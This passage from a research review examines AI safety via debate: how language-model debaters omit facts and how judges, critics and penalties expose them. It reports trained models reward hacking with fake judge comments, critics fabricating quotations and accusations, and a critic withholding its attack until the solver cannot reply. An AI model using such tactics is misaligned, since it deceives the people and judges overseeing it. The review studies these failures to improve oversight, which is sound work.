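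This mainly makes the omission easier to explain. Under the 2019 rules, a debater still has to give up an argument to show a question and answer. The rival also has to know enough to ask about the cables.

The rules let a debater put the same question to a moderate number of copies of its opponent, say ten, and choose which answer to show. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of admitting the omission, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will. But if an honest debater answers carelessly 5% of the time, a dishonest rival has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer it can quote. Judges would need to see how often each answer came up.

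Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but reported no success rate. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but remain unpredictable to a rival that is also a copy. This would be a problem for safety arguments that depend on equilibrium behavior.

### Punishing the omission

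Irving and colleagues propose that judges punish misleading conduct, which could make an omission worth exposing even when the missing fact has little effect on the answer. In the opening example, the rival chose an argument worth 6 points over a fact worth 4. If the speaker would lose the whole debate when the judge agreed that the omission was misleading, the rival would do better to raise the fact if the chance of that ruling was above about 4%.

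The same rule rewards baseless accusations. If failed accusations carry no penalty, a debater gains on average by inventing any accusation with more than a 10% chance of success. Developers could penalise failed accusations, but that would also discourage genuine ones.

| If the accusation fails | Chance of success that makes a true accusation worthwhile | Chance of success that makes a baseless one worthwhile |
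|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 10% |
| The accuser loses 10 points | 18% | 23% |
| The accuser loses the debate | 46% | 46% |

The figures in each row are close or identical, so penalties alone can't separate true accusations from baseless ones. The judge has to uphold true accusations much more often than baseless ones. But a baseless accusation can look plausible, as when a writer in the two-turn story debates wrongly accused an opponent of hiding the aliens' intentions. Irving and colleagues also expect some judges to resist the rule. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and a weaker one that turns out to be misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one.

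Under this rule, the speaker who hid the cables loses even though the bridge is still 64% likely to be safe. That is acceptable if the verdict is used only to train the debaters. Someone deciding whether to close the bridge would need the judge to give a separate probability that it is safe.

The penalty resembles the concealment cost in Kartik and colleagues' model, where a second party makes the first disclose more. That cost applies every time a party hides evidence, whereas a debater incurs the penalty only if the rival raises the omission and the judge upholds the complaint. A developer could make the penalty more certain by checking a random sample of debates against the full record afterwards.

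Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught misleading them should lose. They worried that this rule might work poorly in training. If judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a model that misleads in many ways may gain nothing by misleading in fewer, and may never learn to be honest.

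## What debaters do after being trained to win

Most of the debaters described so far were people, or language models following instructions. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters to win. If exposing omissions wins debates, debaters trained this way should do it more often.

Three recent studies trained debaters, and a fourth used a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. All four measured how often a judge or a debater got the answer right, but none counted how often debaters left out facts or how often their opponents pointed out the omissions. The evidence on omissions comes from comparing different forms of debate and from what the researchers saw in the transcripts.

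### Learning to debate hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used hidden-passage debates about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer to a question, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then wrote a reply.

The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers first trained it on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it debate itself. In each practice debate, one side wrote two openings and two replies for each opening, which gave four finished debates. The judge scored all four, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring speeches. Each of two training rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions.

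The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, retrained on people's verdicts. Before retraining, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. In an earlier study, the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A judge that agrees with consultants too often would make debate look good next to consultancy, so retraining made the comparison fairer.

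The final debater beat the version that had not yet trained against itself in 82.5% of their debates. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debaters, although training had rewarded them only for winning. Consultants trained in a similar way convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

### How much the replies added

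In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two cases directly, and sees each side reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two intermediate formats.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One model's case for its assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the judge's two estimates averaged | 72% |
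| Double consultancy | Both cases together, by consultants who never see each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both opening cases and the replies | 77% |

*Figures are averages over all stages of training.*

Suppose a judge gives one answer an 80% chance after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and gives the other answer a 60% chance after hearing its consultant. These add up to 140%, so the judge has trusted both consultants too much. Averaging corrects for this. The second judgment leaves the first answer a 40% chance, and the average of 80% and 40% is 60%.

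Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore appeared without either side answering the other. The other two may not come from replies either, because the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants. To check, Arnesen and colleagues trained models for single-turn debates, in which neither side can reply. Judges were as accurate with one turn as with two.

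A one-turn debate looks exactly like a one-turn double consultancy to the judge, and the judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. At every stage in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the debaters than with the consultants, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the last stage. Training against a rival seems to have made opening speeches more informative.

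This suggests that the judge learns omitted facts mainly from the rival's own case and gains little from hearing that the other side left them out. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to write useful replies or the judge failed to benefit from them.

Debate led double consultancy mainly on hard questions. The researchers called a question easy if an early version of the debater chose to defend the correct answer, and hard if it chose the wrong one. The two methods were almost level on easy questions, at 82.5% for debate and 82.2% for double consultancy, but debate led by 65.7% to 62.0% on hard ones. Replies could matter more when a question is difficult, but the difference in training could also explain this gap.

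### More quotation and false accusations

By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultants quoted 70% less, though this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

A rival gives a debater a reason to bring evidence, because an unsupported speech looks weak next to a well-supported one. The debaters' new habits also worked on a judge they had never trained with, an ordinary GPT-4o. Debaters who won more often before the retrained judge also won more often before GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they learned seems to have worked only on the judge they trained with.

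When debaters quote more, a passage that one side leaves out is more likely to reach the judge through the other side's case. This happens in one of the published transcripts. The question was what a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend, and the choices were to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The debater for the first answer quoted a proposal he had rehearsed, which includes the words "Temporarily, I'm madly in love with you," but left out his private admission that his love was more than temporary. The rival's opening included that admission, but the rival had not yet seen the first speech, so it could not have been exposing an omission.

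The replies were much worse. The first debater claimed that one of its rival's quotations was not in the story, then quoted the same sentence itself. The transcript marks genuine quotations, so the judge could see that the claim was false. The debater had made a similar accusation in its opening, before it could see anything its rival had written. The rival filled space by quoting a long passage about the man kicking a broken lift door, which has no obvious connection to marriage. The count of quoted words includes material like this.

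In a debate on the same question, an earlier version of the model wrote in its opening that the other side "fails to acknowledge" the man's true intentions, although it had not seen the other side's argument. Counting such complaints would overstate how often debaters expose real omissions. Arnesen and colleagues published debates on only two randomly chosen questions, so the transcripts don't show how common these behaviors were.

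### A critic for mathematical solutions

The researchers assigned each side an answer in the story debates, but the solver chose its own in the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in August 2026. The solver and the critic were copies of a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, working on competition-style problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training.

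When the solver trained without a critic, it soon began reward hacking, which means it earned more reward from the judge without solving more problems. It added comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept unjustified claims. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

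| Source of the solver's reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training. They also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the 2.1-point gain by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

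These figures measure the solver's final answers. The researchers also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, and this agreement held steady for much longer with a critic. Neither measure shows how many missing steps the critic found or overlooked.

### Skipped steps and quibbles

One of the two main strategies the critic learned was to point out steps that the solver really had skipped and claims it hadn't justified. The judge found these criticisms convincing. This is the closest any of the four studies came to exposing an omission.

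A skipped step differs from the missing cable inspection in two ways. First, the judge can see the whole problem and the whole solution, and so can find the gap by reading carefully. Second, nobody established whether the solver skipped the step to hide a weakness or because the step seemed obvious.

The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether the solution is wrong. Suppose a solver gets the right answer but leaves out a step, and would win seven of the judge's eight votes without a critic. If the critic points out the gap and the solver's votes fall to four, the critic's reward rises from 0.125 to 0.5. The criticism is accurate, but it makes the judge less likely to accept a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide by the final answer alone, so a judge who agrees that a step is missing may still have to work out the solution independently.

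The critic's other strategy was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles sometimes won the critic a vote or two but rarely a majority.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, because the zero-sum reward had overridden that instruction. It ended up behaving the same way when trained with instructions to give the strongest evidence against the solver.

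The solver was told in its instructions that an opponent would look for "any possible error or omission, no matter how subtle." It stopped writing the fake comments it had used when there was no critic, but late in training it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The threat of criticism seems to have deterred the crudest tricks better than it deterred incomplete reasoning.

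### Invented faults and the solver's reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer work through most problems, so it had to rely on the debaters.

The critic responded by bluffing. It regularly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it put its claims in bold or capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the weak judge. When the critic did make a valid point, it was nearly always that the solver had copied something incorrectly.

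The judge has the solution in front of it, so it should easily catch a fabricated quotation by searching for the sentence. If this judge failed to do even that, it would probably also accept a false claim that something was missing, because checking that claim requires reading the whole solution.

Letting the solver reply to the critique helped when the judge was weakened. The judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy both held up best with a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With a reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. Preliminary tests with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

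This differs from the story debates, where replies added little. This may be because a reply is most useful when the judge can't check a false criticism itself. The replies weren't well argued, and the solver also used bold text, capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with replies than without them.

### The word-limit dilemma

In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of a critique. The critic wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, the solver earns no extra reward for solving a problem correctly.

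The researchers fixed this by setting a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A debater that exceeded the limit lost part of its reward, in proportion to the excess. The limit applied to critiques and replies, but not to the solution or the private reasoning each debater did first.

The word limits kept the game balanced, but they also make simple omissions easier to expose than complicated ones. In the bridge debate, a critic can mention the unexamined cables in 50 words, but 150 may not be enough to explain the brittle steel.

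So far, Kenton and colleagues have shown the benefits of word limits more clearly than the drawbacks. Peak accuracy was similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, so the shorter limits did no measurable harm on these problems. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Many questions outside mathematics need longer explanations, so a developer might have to choose between a limit too short for the critic to explain its objections and one long enough to let it win by saying too much. Kenton and colleagues suggest using stronger judges or less restrictive rules, but have not tested either with longer explanations.

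### Saving the attack for the last turn

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones from a standard set of competition mathematics problems. In the longer of two formats, the critic attacked the solution, the solver replied, and the critic spoke again.

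The solver gave more correct answers as training went on, but the judge's verdicts got worse. With the weak judge, the solver did better than one trained without a critic and worse than one trained on the true answers. After about 50 steps of training in the longer format, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, often by calling it incomplete or less than a full proof. The critic made these accusations of omission whether or not anything important was missing, and they swayed the weak judge.

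In the longer format, the critic also learned to hide its attack. It said in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, which left the solver with nothing to answer, then declared the solution wrong in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab." If the critic has a genuine objection, holding it back until the end is a strategic omission, which the critic learned from being trained to win. Kovařík and Carey's formal model had suggested the same advantage for whoever speaks last.

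The solver improved even though the judge rejected its correct work, which can happen if the judge rejects wrong solutions even more often. Suppose that after a harsh critique, the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much on average as a wrong one, so the solver has a reason to get the answer right. But if 80% of its solutions are correct, the judge's verdicts match the truth only 35% of the time. A debate can therefore train a good solver even when most of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

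The results fit together better when set beside those of Kenton and colleagues.

| Debate | Last speaker | What happened to the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Critic | Stayed reliable for much longer than with no critic |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Critic | Less reliable, with the critic inventing faults |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge, solver replies | Solver | More reliable than with a critique alone |
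| Wells and colleagues, weaker judge, longer format | Critic | Rejected many more correct solutions |
| Wells and colleagues, stronger judge, longer format | Critic | Also rejected more correct solutions, but more gradually |

Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge performed well. That judge was more capable, and the critic was limited to 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed speeches of up to 768 tokens (pieces of words), or several hundred words. The experiments also differed in several other ways, including the difficulty of the problems, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

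Wells and colleagues consider their findings preliminary. The published curves come from one run of each format, and the researchers spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on the instructions for the version without a critic. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver shows that an objection is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Simultaneous statements would remove the critic's advantage, but a false claim in the last round would still go unanswered. They measured the solver's accuracy and the judge's errors, but did not check how many of the critic's complaints about missing material were true.

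### Choosing the most damaging critique

Training a debater is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), simulated training by selecting the best of many samples. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. They then imitated a better-trained solver by drawing up to 20 solutions and keeping the one the judge rated highest, or a better-trained critic by drawing ten critiques and keeping the most damaging. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was an open model, Qwen3.6-35B. Because each problem cost around $500, they tested only 28, drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in a language called Lean.

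Without a critic, choosing the judge's favourite solutions made the solver less accurate in programming and proofs, because the judge's preferences were a poor guide to correctness. Adding a critic generally helped, but an ordinary critique helped about as much as the most damaging of ten critiques. A reply from the solver raised accuracy further in programming and puzzles but lowered it in proofs.

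On average, trying harder to win made the critic only slightly more useful. Arcadia Alignment gives a possible reason in a follow-up comment. With ten critiques, the judge can read them all and average its ten estimates, or the critic can choose the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing had almost none, except in programming debates with replies. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that untrained critics provide most of their benefit in a single independent critique.

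The results behind this average varied by problem. Choosing the most damaging critique helped on five of the ten programming problems, because better critiques identified a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic could not find a failing input, and choosing the most damaging critique made the results worse because it selected critiques that were more persuasive but no more accurate. The benefit of competition again depended on whether the rival could find the missing fact.

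One of the successful critiques contained an error. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point on a set of branches joined at the centre. The solver had guessed a formula that fitted the example in the question. One critic tested small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula matched them all, then insisted it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic tried two branches with one point each, where the formula gives 6 steps. It said the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

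The formula is wrong, but so is the critic's correction. The walk takes one step to reach the first point. From there, each attempt to reach the other point takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so it needs two attempts, or four steps, on average, which makes the correct answer 5. The judge reached the right verdict partly because of a false claim, but its accuracy score only measures whether the verdict was right.

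Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics could not check their objections privately before raising them. Some raised several objections, realised that each was mistaken, and only then found a real fault. By then the judge was less inclined to believe them. A critic that can check its objections privately first, as Kenton and colleagues' critic could, avoids this problem.

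The two studies appear to disagree about whether a critic needs training. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that critics who did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. A solver that trains for a long time against an unchanging critic may learn what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's method might not reveal this, because choosing the best of 20 solutions exploits a critic's weaknesses much less. The group says a stronger critic may help only once the solver has begun to exploit an ordinary one. Like the other studies, its study measured whether the chosen solutions were correct and did not measure omissions.

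### Solvers with instructions to mislead

In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give a wrong final answer, so it had to mislead the judge to win. At first it obeyed, but it made unexplained leaps, carelessly left things out, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to answer incorrectly.

Training removed this behaviour. The solver came to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with ordinary instructions. The researchers suggest that it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

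That is encouraging for supporters of debate, but it provides little evidence that the rival caused the result. The solver abandoned its instructions even without a critic, presumably because the judge alone could reject many of its clumsy wrong answers. The critic helped by keeping the judge reliable for longer afterwards. A debater that had learned to leave out one well-chosen fact would be a harder test than one instructed to be wrong.

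The researchers also told some critics to mislead the judge. Before training, such a critic often overlooked obvious errors or conceded that a flawed solution was sound. With the weakened judge, it later invented arithmetic mistakes, and training did not correct this. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic, though the judge's verdicts were worse.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

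If a zero-sum reward trains critics to attack correct solutions, a developer could instead reward them for leading the judge to the right verdict. This requires knowing the correct answers, which developers won't have for the questions where they most need debate. The method can still show whether a critic is able to convince the judge of the truth.

Kenton and colleagues tested this with a solver that did not change during training. One critic was rewarded for correctly labeling each solution right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded only when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what it wrote, and it also improved, but slowly.

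The first result shows that the model could learn to tell good solutions from bad ones, so a lack of knowledge probably wasn't the second critic's main obstacle. The critic struggled to change the judge's mind. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have varied too much for the critic to learn which explanations worked, or that the judge may have held too firmly to its first impression. They did not analyse the transcripts from this experiment, so it is unclear whether the critic named the right flaw and the judge dismissed it, or the critic knew a solution was wrong but could not explain why.
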